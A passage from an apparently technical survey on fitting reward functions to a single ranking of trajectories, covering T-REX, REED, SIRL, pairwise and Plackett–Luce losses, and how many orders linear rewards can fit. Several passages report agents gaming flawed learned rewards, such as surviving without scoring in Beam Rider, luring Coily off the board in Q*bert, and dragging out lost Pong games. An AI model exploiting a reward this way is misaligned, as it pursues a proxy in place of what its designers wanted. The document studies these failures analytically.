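Training on all five tasks beat the self-supervised tasks alone in every game. It beat the ranking task alone in only three, and the lead in Enduro was far smaller than the variation between games. In Space Invaders, adding the self-supervised tasks lowered the score by about a quarter. Most clearly, the self-supervised tasks were not enough by themselves. In three of the five games, they led to policies that scored below the best run in the ranking, presumably because the 64 features did not represent what the score depended on in a form the weights could use.

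One incident suggests that the self-supervised tasks can still prevent serious mistakes. An earlier version of the method, which did not use all of these tasks, learned a poor reward for Beam Rider. The policy trained on that reward tapped left and right to keep its ship between two lines of enemy fire, so it survived for a long time but scored almost nothing. This was a single case, and the missing tasks may not have been the cause.

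### Training features to predict what happens next

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning forward dynamics alone reduces the number of comparisons needed. Their method, REED, computes features from a state and an action together. One linear layer uses these features to predict the encoding of the next state, and another uses them to predict the reward.

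The method works with continued feedback. Before each round of questions, the network trains on all the transitions the policy has generated so far, including those nobody has compared. The judge then makes some comparisons, and the program fits the reward to them. Only the comparisons require effort from the judge, so the network can learn the features from far more behaviour than the judge sees.

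REED has two versions, which differ in how they check a prediction. The distillation version makes the predicted encoding as similar as possible to the actual one. The contrastive version uses the prediction to pick out the true next state from a set of candidates.

Metcalf and colleagues added both versions to PEBBLE, a method that collects comparisons during training. A program made the comparisons using the true reward. Each score below is the ratio of the policy's true reward to that of a policy trained directly on the true reward, averaged over the whole of training. The scores therefore reflect speed of learning as well as final performance.

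| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | With distillation | With contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walker | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Running cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | Collapsed | 0.65 |
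| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | Collapsed | 0.47 |

The gains with 50 answers are large, though the contrastive version did worse than PEBBLE alone on the four-legged walker. Metcalf and colleagues claim in their abstract that 50 answers with REED match 500 without it on the three movement tasks. The scores above support this only for the four-legged walker, where the score is 0.65 with REED and 50 answers, and 0.56 without REED and with 500. The abstract also reports 83% for REED on that task, but in the detailed results REED scores 65% and a rival method scores 83%.

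On the two robot-arm tasks, the distillation version gave every state the same encoding, the useless solution described earlier. Consecutive observations in these tasks are so similar that the network could match them without representing anything. The contrastive version avoided this because it is trained to pick out the true next state, which is impossible when all encodings are identical.

PEBBLE with a different self-supervised task, based on altered copies of images, scored 5.6% on the two-legged walker with 50 answers, against 5.5% for PEBBLE alone. With 1,000 answers, the added task raised the score to roughly four times PEBBLE's. So when answers are few, the benefit seems to come from predicting the dynamics rather than from having an extra task of any kind.

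These results apply only partly to a single ranking made in advance. REED's encoder keeps receiving new behaviour as the policy changes, whereas 12 ranked runs may show little variety. Metcalf and colleagues found smaller gains when the data were less varied. If unranked runs exist, adding them to the encoder's training data would help.

### Features that people teach

Bobu and Wiggert's group had people teach a robot arm one feature at a time. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, a person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, then moves it away until the distance seems safe. The recorded path, called a feature trace, starts where the feature is high and ends where it is low.

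A trace ranks states by a single feature instead of by overall worth. Each state should have a higher feature value than every later state, so a trace with 31 states, the average in one experiment, provides 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces provide 4,650. A network learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the feature's value in place of the return. By default, the method also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one, which puts separate traces on a common scale.

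The robot learned height above the table and distance from the laptop well from just four expert traces each. A feature that depended on two objects took many more. The researchers also had to train on either positions or rotations, because the network learned accidental correlations when given both. A person therefore still had to decide which raw measurements were relevant to each feature.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each feature. Their features were much closer in accuracy to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. Complete rewards learned with taught features usually did better than a network trained on demonstrations alone, though the advantage was less clear when novices had taught the features.

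The same work describes how to detect a missing feature. When a person pushes the robot's arm to correct it, the robot calculates the smallest push that would produce the same change in the known features. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something else, so the robot prompts them to teach a new feature. A ranking provides no comparable signal, because it records which behaviour the judge prefers but not what they would change about it.

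Teaching features one by one requires people to know what they care about and demonstrate each feature separately. SIRL instead has a person pick the two most similar of three trajectories. Training then moves the features of those two closer together and pushes the third away, until its distance from each of them exceeds the distance between them by a set margin. With a margin of 1, if the similar pair are 2 apart, the third must be at least 3 from both.

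Similarity judgments have an advantage over preferences for learning features. Someone who prefers one of two paths for the mug may not care today how close it passes to the laptop, so their preferences contain no information about that feature. They may still see the two paths as different, because on another day that distance would matter to them.

In simulation, features trained on 1,000 similarity answers predicted new preferences better than autoencoding, preference training or starting from scratch. With only 100 answers on the robot arm, the predictions were no better than chance. In a study with ten people, each person answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers trained one set of features on all the answers. A linear fit recovered the true features from these learned features about twice as accurately as from random ones, and the learned features also predicted each person's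 preferences better.

The improvement was smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to choose when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. The researchers had described both features to the participants beforehand, so the study doesn't show whether similarity judgements can uncover features that nobody has named.

SIRL's features also describe whole trajectories instead of single states. A program can use them to choose between complete paths, but a reward built on them doesn't divide into one number per state the way the linear reward in T-REX's successor does.

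### Too few features or too many

If the feature list omits something the judge cares about, it may be impossible to fit a reward to the correct ranking. Adding features makes this less likely, but with enough features, a reward can fit a short ranking in any order.

A linear reward with one feature can rank 12 trajectories in only two orders, by increasing or decreasing feature total. With two features, as the weight vector rotates through a full circle, the order changes only when the vector is perpendicular to the difference between two trajectories' feature totals. Each of the 66 pairs of trajectories has two such directions, so the weights can produce at most 132 orders. With 11 features, every order is possible as long as the 12 vectors of feature totals don't all lie in one hyperplane, because the 11 weights can then set the 11 gaps between neighbours in the ranking.

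| Number of features | Orders of 12 trajectories that some weights reproduce |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 132 |
| 3 | 3,852 |
| 4 | 65,472 |
| 11 or more | 479,001,600 (all of them) |

With 12 runs and four features, a random ranking of the runs has about one chance in 7,300 of being fitted perfectly, so a perfect fit is good evidence that the features reflect what the judge cared about. With 12 runs and 64 features, as in the Atari experiments, a perfect fit is no evidence of this, because any ranking, even the reverse, would fit just as well.

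This count assumes the features were fixed before anybody saw the ranking. A feature learned from the ranking counts as only one feature, but it can fit the ranking more flexibly than a fixed one. The network that computed Katz's one extra feature had about 600 parameters and only 70 answers to train on, which may be why it failed for one driver. Training features on other data, such as unranked runs, traces or similarity judgements, avoids this problem. It doesn't reduce the number of weights, so the feature list must still be short for a perfect fit to be informative.

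Brown and colleagues' 64 features still led to policies that beat the best ranked run in all five games. One reason is that their method fixes the overall size of the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, weights that separate good runs from bad ones widely then fit the rankings better than weights that barely separate them, even if both put the runs in the right order. The fit therefore favours features whose totals rise strongly from the worst run to the best. These features may well reflect skill, but in a game where better players survive longer, a feature that only tracks elapsed time would rise in the same way.

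## Fitting the reward to the ranking

Once the designer has chosen the features and frozen the encoder, only the weights are unknown. Most methods find them by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that give the observed ranking the highest probability. That probability can come from the Bradley–Terry model, applied to every pair in the ranking, or from the Plackett–Luce model, applied to the whole ranking.

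### The pairwise loss

For each pair of trajectories, let d be the feature total of the better one minus the feature total of the worse one. With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry model gives the judge's answer the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d)).

If the answers are independent of one another, the probability of all of them is the product of the separate values of p. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

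L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−w·d)), with the sum running over all pairs.

This is the pairwise logistic loss. A pair contributes almost nothing if the weights put it in the right order by a wide margin, and 0.69 if they give both trajectories the same return. If they put it in the wrong order by a wide margin, it contributes roughly the gap between the two returns. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, uses the same formula, so ordinary statistical software can fit the weights.

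To minimise the loss, a program computes its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The gradient is

∇L(w) = −Σ (1 − p) d.

Each pair therefore moves the weights in the direction of its own d, in proportion to 1 − p, the probability that the current weights give to the wrong ordering. Pairs with p already close to 1 have little influence on the next step.

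The loss is also convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. Its second derivative along any direction v in the space of weights is Σ p(1 − p)(v·d)², where no term can be negative. The search therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that fits worse than the best weights, wherever it starts.

This argument holds only if the features are frozen. If the encoder keeps training, d changes along with the weights, the loss is generally no longer convex, and different starting points can lead to different rewards, which is a good reason to keep the best of many attempts, as Katz and colleagues did. Even with frozen features, more than one set of weights can minimise the convex loss, because it is flat in any direction v for which v·d is zero for every pair.

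### An example with four runs

Suppose a judge ranks four attempts by a walking robot, and the two features are the distance covered and the time before falling. We first try the weights (1, 0), which reward distance and ignore time.

| Run | Distance | Time survived | Return with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 (best) | 5 | 8 | 5 |

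The returns are in the right order. Of the six pairs, two have a gap of 1, one a gap of 2, two a gap of 3 and one a gap of 4. The corresponding probabilities are 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, and multiplying the probabilities for all six pairs gives a likelihood of about 0.42.

Adding up (1 − p)d over the six pairs gives (1.13, 1.80), so the first step raises both weights, the one on time more. Much of the increase in the time weight comes from runs 3 and 4. They differ by 3 in time but by only 1 in distance, so the current weights give the wrong order a 27% chance. Adding a tenth of the sum to the weights moves them to about (1.11, 0.18) and raises the likelihood from 0.42 to 0.59.

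### The Plackett–Luce likelihood

In the Plackett–Luce model, the judge repeatedly picks the best remaining trajectory, and the chance of each pick is proportional to the exponential of that trajectory's return. If τ₁ is the best of m trajectories and τₘ the worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

P(ranking) = Π exp(R(τₖ)) / Σ exp(R(τⱼ)),

where the product runs over k from 1 to m, and each sum covers only the trajectories still available at that stage, from j = k to m. With two trajectories, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

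For the walking robot with weights (1, 0), the chance of picking run 4 from all four is 0.70. The chance of then picking run 3 from the other three is 0.84, and the chance of preferring run 2 to run 1 is 0.73. The product of these chances is the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the ranking, about 0.43, which is almost the same as the pairwise likelihood. Its negative logarithm is also convex in the weights when the features are frozen. Each stage of the ranking contributes to the gradient the difference between the chosen trajectory's feature total and the average feature total of the available trajectories, weighted by their chances of selection.

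The two likelihoods differ more when the judge makes a serious mistake. The table shows each likelihood, still with weights (1, 0), when the judge moves one run to the wrong end of the ranking and keeps the other three in order.

| Mistake | Pairwise likelihood | Plackett–Luce likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The best run comes last | 0.00014 | 0.00021 |
| The worst run comes first | 0.00014 | 0.0079 |

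The pairwise formula treats putting the worst of four runs first and putting the best last as equally unlikely, because each mistake reverses three pairs with the same gaps. Under Plackett–Luce, putting the worst run first takes only one very unlikely choice, while putting the best run last means passing it over three times. A Plackett–Luce fit will therefore distort the weights more to explain a good run near the bottom than a bad run near the top. This matters if judges make one of these errors more often, for example by missing good runs that look untidy.

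### Why the weights can grow without limit

Doubling the weights in the example doubles every return. This leaves their order and the optimal policy unchanged but raises the likelihood.

| Weights | Pairwise likelihood | Plackett–Luce likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| (1, 0) | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| (2, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| (4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (10, 0) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

The same thing happens with any ranking that some weights reproduce without ties. For those weights, w·d is positive for every pair, so scaling w up makes every term log(1 + exp(−w·d)) smaller. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights are best. With weights of (10, 0), the model assigns a probability above 99.99% to the judge preferring run 2 to run 1 if asked again. One ranking of four runs cannot justify that much confidence. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps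 returns finite weights, but their size depends on when it stopped.

Mistakes in the ranking don't always stop the weights from growing for ever. Suppose the judge swaps runs 1 and 2. The features change from run 2 to run 3 by exactly twice their change from run 1 to run 2, so any linear reward that ranks run 1 above run 2 must also rank run 2 above run 3. No linear reward can therefore reproduce the judge's order. But time minus distance equals 1 for each of the three worst runs and 3 for the best. Adding more of this combination to the reward always improves the fit to the three pairs that include run 4 and doesn't affect the other three, so the weights keep growing.

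One remedy is to limit the length of the weight vector. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) does this in its analysis of linear rewards with fixed features. Its bound on the error in the weights includes a factor of 2 + exp(−M) + exp(M), where M is the largest reward that the limits on the features and weights allow. Raising M from 1 to 5 raises this factor from about 5 to about 150. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be much smaller, but the factor grows with M because answers that are nearly certain in advance provide little information about how large the weights are.

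Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero. This has no effect on the possible rankings when every item has its own yes-or-no feature, because adding the same number to all the weights then changes no comparison. With other features, it can rule out rewards that fit the ranking. In the walking example, the only rewards left are multiples of time minus distance, and none of them can reproduce the ranking.

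With a length limit of 1, the best pairwise weights in the example are about (0.62, 0.78), with a likelihood of 0.71. The weights (1, 0) have the same length but a likelihood of only 0.42, so the limit lets the likelihood separate directions that all give the right order. The limit also affects which direction fits best, which makes it an assumption about the reward as well as a numerical safeguard. With a very small limit, the best weight on time is about 1.4 times the weight on distance. This ratio falls to 1.25 with a limit of 1 and to almost 1 with a very large limit, because the fit then depends almost entirely on the pair that is hardest to separate.

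The other remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before anyone sees the ranking. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, adds half the squared length of w to the loss. Once the weights are large, increasing them further raises this term by more than it lowers the rest of the loss. The most probable weights in the example become about (0.54, 0.69), and they are unique because the added term curves upwards in every direction.

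Both remedies depend on the units of the features. If the designer records distance in centimetres instead of metres, the same reward needs a weight a hundred times smaller, so the limit or prior hardly restrains it. It is sensible to put the features on comparable scales before fitting.

The 2020 method of Brown and colleagues fixes the length of the weight vector, w, at 1 and multiplies every difference in returns by a constant, β, that represents how reliable the judgements are. β and the length of w affect the probabilities only through their product, so β now plays the role of the length. If the weights fit the ranking perfectly, estimating β by maximum likelihood would make it grow without limit too.

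### Pairs from one ranking are not independent

The pairwise loss treats a ranking of four runs as six independent answers, one for each pair. Six answers can combine in 64 ways, but only 24 of these form a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as run 1 beating run 2, run 2 beating run 3, and run 3 beating run 1. A judge who has to produce a ranking cannot give such answers, yet the pairwise formula assigns them some probability. With weights of zero, it gives each of the 24 rankings a probability of 1/64, for a total of 37.5%, while Plackett–Luce gives each ranking 1/24.

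The difference increases with the length of the ranking. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for learning rewards from preferences, notes that a comparison between two trajectories provides at most one bit of information. Sixty-six independent comparisons could therefore provide up to 66 bits, whereas a full ranking of 12 trajectories provides at most 29.

When the weights are close to zero, so that all orders are about equally likely, the pairwise loss for a ranking of 12 trajectories curves on average 3.7 times as sharply as the Plackett–Luce loss. The ratio is 1.6 for four trajectories, and with only two trajectories the losses are identical. A sharper curve leaves a narrower range of weights that fit almost as well as the best. Combined with a prior, the pairwise loss therefore makes one ranking of 12 trajectories count for nearly as much as four such rankings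 would under the Plackett–Luce loss.

Splitting a ranking into pairs can still lead to the correct weights. If a judge follows the Plackett–Luce model, the chance that one trajectory ranks above another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, whatever else is in the ranking. Each term in the pairwise loss is then correct, although the loss wrongly treats the terms as independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pairwise and Plackett–Luce estimates both approach the true weights as the number of separately ranked sets grows, but that Plackett–Luce eventually gives the smaller error. They confirmed this in simulations with three features, sets of four or nine items, and between 10 and 500 rankings, where Plackett–Luce had a larger advantage with nine items.

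These results assume that the judge follows the Plackett–Luce model, and they apply to many rankings, not to one. The analysis also concerns short lists, because people find it hard to compare many items at once, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of seven. A single ranking of 12 runs falls outside these conditions, so the main reason to use Plackett–Luce there is that it does not overstate the evidence.

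Correlated pairs caused a problem in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that workers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same response in as many as eight separate updates of the network.

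The researchers instead treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a training batch and averaged their losses. Each batch had 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. The network processed each response only once per batch, which saved computation, and its predictions on held-out data improved greatly, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. They still trained for only one pass through the data, because further passes quickly caused overfitting.

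The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this kind of grouping as typical practice and gives another reason for averaging the pairs. A prompt with nine responses has six times as many pairs as a prompt with four, so without averaging it would have six times the influence on the model.

Grouping helped InstructGPT because its training data had rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A single ranking forms only one group, so grouping doesn't help. If the features are frozen and the program fully minimises the loss, the order of the updates doesn't affect the result either. Averaging matters only when there is a prior, and it then overcorrects, because dividing the loss from 66 pairs by 66 makes the whole ranking count as one comparison. Plackett–Luce doesn't require a divisor.

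### T-REX, the standard recipe

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) uses the pairwise loss to train a whole network instead of only a linear reward head. The aim is to use poor attempts to learn a reward that leads to better behaviour than any of those attempts. Brown and colleagues describe the following procedure for Atari games.

1. Train an agent on the true game score, save a copy of it every 50 updates, and have 12 of the copies play one full game each. Rank the 12 games by score.
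2. Black out the score and the number of lives on every image.
3. Draw 6,000 pairs of segments, each 50 to 100 observations long. Both segments in a pair have the same length, and the one from the better game wins.
4. Train a network to give the winning segment the higher total reward.
5. Discard the true score and train a new agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

In the first step, the schedule for saving the agent varied by game. The researchers saved the Seaquest agent every five updates because it improved so quickly. They started saving the Enduro agent only after 3,000 updates because it scored nothing before then.

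The reward network receives a stack of four frames. Four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, feed a layer of 64 units, and a final layer combines these into one number. The reward is thus a linear function of 64 features, as in the previous sections, except that the features change as the network trains. Training takes 30,000 steps.

Blacking out the score prevents the network from learning to read it. In several games, Brown and colleagues also hid other information, including the car's race position in Enduro, the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the number of remaining enemies in Beam Rider. Choosing what to hide required knowledge of each game, so even though the method learns features from raw images, people still made some decisions about what those features could use.

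The 6,000 segment pairs provide varied images, but they come from only 12 games. Each game appears in about 1,000 pairs on average, so misplacing one game in the ranking can produce hundreds of wrong labels. Brown and colleagues suggest that the method extrapolates well because so many pairwise constraints prevent overfitting. This effect is smaller than the number of pairs implies, because every label follows from the ranking of the same 12 games.

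### The time-order rule

T-REX first picks a segment from the worse game, then one from the better game that starts at the same time step or later. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing both segments at random. They think this is because the rule avoids comparing a late stage of a poor game with an early stage of a good one, where the poor game may be further ahead, and because it encourages rewards that increase as the game progresses.

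However, the rule also makes elapsed time an almost perfect predictor of the labels. The winning segment never starts earlier than the losing one, so a reward equal to the time since the start of the game would rank every pair correctly unless both segments started at the same step. Such a reward would contain no information about how well anyone played. The network receives only images, not the time, but many games visibly show time passing, for example through the number of bricks left in Breakout. That number also measures progress well, so the shortcut does no harm there. In a game where time passes without progress, the shortcut could teach the agent merely to keep the game going.

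The way T-REX passes the reward to the new agent may strengthen this tendency. The pairwise loss doesn't fix the scale of the reward, so Brown and colleagues put each state's reward through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every step then gives a positive reward, so a longer game gives a higher total unless its states are much worse.

Passing the rewards through a sigmoid can also change the order of the returns. Suppose one run has rewards of 6 and 0, and another has rewards of 2 and 2. The first run has the higher return, 6 against 4. After the sigmoid, the returns are about 1.50 and 1.76, so the second run's is higher. The agent in T-REX therefore maximises something slightly different from the reward that was fitted to the ranking.

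### Results

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with two imitation methods, one that copies behaviour from observations alone and one that also uses the actions. They also checked whether the learned reward gave higher returns to games with higher actual scores, including games much better than any in the ranking.

| Game | Best ranked game | T-REX | Better imitation method | Learned reward tracked the score |
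|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | Well |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | Well |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | Well |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | Well |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 | Well |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | Poorly |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | Poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | Poorly |

T-REX scored higher than the best ranked demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than twice as high in four of them. In the first five games, the learned reward seems to be the reason. In Space Invaders, for example, the image with the highest predicted reward showed all the aliens destroyed and the protective barriers intact, although no ranked demonstration had reached that point.

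Q*bert has the highest score relative to the best ranked game, but it offers the weakest support for the method, because a high score in this game is only weak evidence that the learned reward was right. The agent found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which never happened in the ranked games, and the learned reward predicted the true score poorly. Training on the crowd's labels, despite their errors, produced an even higher score.

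In Pong, T-REX overfitted to the ranked games. The agent learned to play long games that it neither won nor lost by much, presumably because every ranked game was a defeat and better players took longer to lose. Length would then be a good sign of skill within the ranking but not beyond it. The agent's average score of −2.0 beat the best ranked game but was still a loss.

Brown and colleagues attribute the score of 0 in Hero to poor extrapolation and to the game's complexity, since the player must get through a maze, blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. They saw similar failures when they used 12 playthroughs by human novices, ranked by score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but did worse in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against the novice's 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360), which both involve mazes and competing objectives.

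These scores, like those for the crowd's labels, all come from the best of three training runs. Picking the best run requires the true score, which a person who needs to learn a reward doesn't have. The rankings in these tests also came from the true score, so they contained no mistakes.

For simulated robots, T-REX used 5,000 pairs of segments, each 50 steps long, and averaged the rewards of five separately trained networks. It also added a standard penalty for using too much force. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so the learned reward was necessary. T-REX failed most clearly on a four-legged robot, which travelled 7 units when the best ranked attempt had travelled 55. For this robot, the learned reward tracked true performance less closely than for the others.

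Another robot's poorest attempts were mostly crawling, and T-REX extrapolated from them to a policy that crawled faster. T-REX produced a better gait when it was given better attempts, in which the robot had begun trying to walk upright. A ranking of crawls can show that faster is better, but not that walking upright is possible.

Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX with a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues that combined demonstrations with feedback during training. That method used 3,400 preference labels, against at most 66 comparisons for T-REX, and started from far better demonstrations. It scored higher in four of the seven games both were tested on, including Hero, where it scored 35,000. T-REX did better in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest. This is a strong result for T-REX with about 2% of the labels, though the other method's extra feedback, better demonstrations or both seem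 to have been decisive in Hero.

### What later work changed

The 2020 successor to T-REX fits only the linear head, on a frozen encoder. This makes the loss convex and fast enough to compute that the successor can replace T-REX's single best fit with a posterior. Trained on the same 12 ranked games, it scored higher than T-REX in Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders, and lower in Enduro and Seaquest. In Space Invaders, the difference was much smaller than the variation in score from one game to the next.

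In Breakout, the successor scored far above T-REX even when its encoder trained only on the ranking, without the added self-supervised tasks. That improvement must have come from something else, perhaps fitting the weights separately or ordinary variation between training runs.

Later software also makes it easier to use a ranking without splitting it into pairs. Bıyık and colleagues' library accepts full rankings as well as pairwise answers, and lets the designer supply the probability model for them. It also allows features of a whole trajectory that are not sums over its states. For example, a designer could count a fall near the end of a run differently from one near the start, without changing how the program fits the weights. As with SIRL's features, a reward that uses such features applies only to complete runs.

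## What a single ranking can and cannot determine

Each method in the previous section returns one set of weights, but many other sets reproduce the same ranking. These sets can rank other trajectories completely differently.

### The cone of allowed weights

Weights reproduce a strict ranking if they give every trajectory a higher return than the one just below it. A ranking of m trajectories therefore imposes m − 1 conditions, one for each pair of neighbours. These determine the order of every other pair, so the 66 pairs among 12 trajectories give only 11 separate conditions.

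Each condition has the form w·d > 0, where w is the weight vector and d is the difference between two neighbours' feature totals. If a weight vector satisfies every condition, so does any positive multiple of it, and so does the sum of any two such vectors. The allowed weights therefore form a cone with its tip at zero. Only the direction of the weights affects the order, so the width of the cone measures how much the ranking leaves undetermined.

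In the walking example, the feature totals for distance and time survived were (1, 2), (2, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 8), from worst to best. The differences between neighbours are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Since (1, 1) and (2, 2) point the same way, only two conditions remain:

weight on distance + weight on time > 0

weight on distance + 3 × weight on time > 0

The directions that satisfy both span about 153 degrees out of 360. They include rewarding distance alone, rewarding survival alone, and some rewards that penalise distance. Distance and time rose together in these runs, so a large reward for time can outweigh the penalty. Comparing just two of the runs would have left 180 degrees, so ranking all four ruled out only about 27 degrees more.

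Suppose the robot makes a fifth attempt in which it stands still and stays upright for a long time, with a feature total of (0, 12). Rewarding distance alone puts this run last, and rewarding survival alone puts it first. The judge's ranking of this run therefore removes a large part of the cone.

| Where the judge places the standing run | Directions still allowed |
|---|---|
| First | 84° |
| Second | 22° |
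| Third | 17° |
| Fourth | 7° |
| Last | 24° |

If the judge ranks the standing run last, the weight on distance must be positive and the weight on time must be less than a tenth of the weight on distance. This rules out rewarding survival alone. The best fit to the original four runs, about (0.62, 0.78), reproduces their ranking perfectly but gives the standing run far too high a return, about 9.4, which is level with the best walking run.

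A different fifth run might not have narrowed the cone. For example, a run with totals of (3, 4) lies on the line between runs 2 and 3, so ranking it between them leaves the cone at 153 degrees, as would ranking a hundred more runs on that line. Which runs the judge ranks matters more than how many. The standing run is informative because it is good on one feature and bad on the other, whereas the first four runs improved on both together.

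### What the ranking determines about new runs

One new run beats another under all the allowed weights only if the difference in their feature totals is a sum of non-negative multiples of the neighbour differences. In the four-run example, a run is certain to be better than another if it goes further and lasts longer, with the extra time between one and three times the extra distance. For example, a run with totals of (8, 12) must beat run 4, because it goes 3 further and lasts 4 longer. But the ranking does not determine whether going further in the same time is an improvement.

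With more features, the ranking determines much less. Suppose there are 12 ranked runs and 64 features, as in the Atari experiments of Brown and colleagues. The 11 differences between neighbouring runs span at most 11 dimensions. This leaves at least 53 independent directions in which the weights can change by any amount without affecting the gaps between the ranked runs or the likelihood of the ranking. In the driving example, if none of the ranked drives had a collision, a weight of −20 on collisions would fit just as well as a weight of 20.

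A fitting program still has to return some weight in the directions along which the ranked runs do not vary. If it limits the length of the weight vector, or uses a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, that weight is zero, because any other value would add length without improving the fit. This amounts to assuming that whatever did not vary among the ranked runs does not matter. The assumption is sensible for the colour of the sky but would be terrible for collisions, and a ranking of careful drives contains no information that distinguishes the two.

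### How many orders a linear reward can produce

Each order that a linear reward can produce has its own cone of weights, and together these cones fill the space of weights. Counting the cones therefore shows how many rankings some linear reward could fit. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out this number, taking as his example an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes. Let Q(m, k) be the number of orders of m trajectories that linear rewards with k features can produce. Then

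Q(m + 1, k) = Q(m, k) + m·Q(m, k − 1),

where Q(m, 1) = 2 and Q(2, k) = 2. The formula assumes that the feature totals are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on.

It works because adding a trajectory to the existing m splits some of their cones. For each old trajectory, the weights that tie it with the new one form a flat surface through zero, one dimension lower than the whole space. Cover shows that this surface passes through exactly Q(m, k − 1) of the existing cones and splits each in two. Two such surfaces meet only where both old trajectories tie with the new one, and hence with each other. Those weights already lie on a boundary between cones, so the new surfaces never cross inside a cone. Each of the m surfaces therefore adds Q(m, k − 1) cones.

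For 12 trajectories and three features, the last step is Q(12, 3) = Q(11, 3) + 11 × Q(11, 2) = 2,642 + 11 × 110 = 3,852.

| Number of features | Possible orders of 12 trajectories | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 132 | 0.00003% |
| 3 | 3,852 | 0.0008% |
| 6 | 5,340,588 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 27,397,768 | 5.7% |
| 9 | 237,913,920 | 49.7% |
| 10 | 399,168,000 | 83.3% |
| 11 or more | 479,001,600 | 100% |

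With 12 ranked runs, a designer can use about six features before a perfect fit stops being convincing. With seven features, a random ranking would have more than a 5% chance of fitting perfectly. With 64 features, any ranking of up to 65 runs has a linear reward that fits it perfectly, and the chance of fitting a random ranking falls below 5% only at about 72 runs.

A fit can also be uninformative when there are few features. In the walking example, runs 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line, so linear rewards can produce only eight orders of the four runs, instead of the 12 they could produce if the runs were in general position. The judge's order and its exact reverse together cover 307 of the 360 degrees of possible weight directions, so a direction picked at random would give one of these two orders 85% of the time.

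The positions of the feature totals also affect which orders are possible. Cover gives the example of four points in a plane, one of them inside the triangle formed by the other three. Linear rewards can still produce 12 orders, but none puts the inner point first or last. So if three drives are extreme in different ways and a judge prefers a fourth that lies between them, no linear reward on these features can reproduce that judgement. The designer would have to add a feature that measures closeness to the preferred style.

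### How segments change the count

T-REX, which trains a reward on segments and gives each segment the rank of its run, imposes many more conditions on the weights. Suppose 12 runs are each cut into six separate segments. Every segment of a run must score higher than all six segments of the run ranked just below it, which gives 36 conditions for each pair of neighbouring runs and 396 in total. The differences among the 72 segments can cover all 64 dimensions, which may leave no direction in which the weights can change freely. Most arbitrary rankings of the runs would then be impossible to fit perfectly.

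However, the judge gave only one ranking of 12 runs. The additional conditions come from assuming that every part of a better run is better than every part of a worse one. If the behaviour within each run is steady, its segments have almost the same features, and the 396 conditions constrain the reward little more than the 11 comparisons between neighbouring runs. If the behaviour varies, even the true reward will violate some of the conditions. High accuracy on the segments is better evidence than a perfect fit to whole runs, but by much less than the number of segment pairs suggests.

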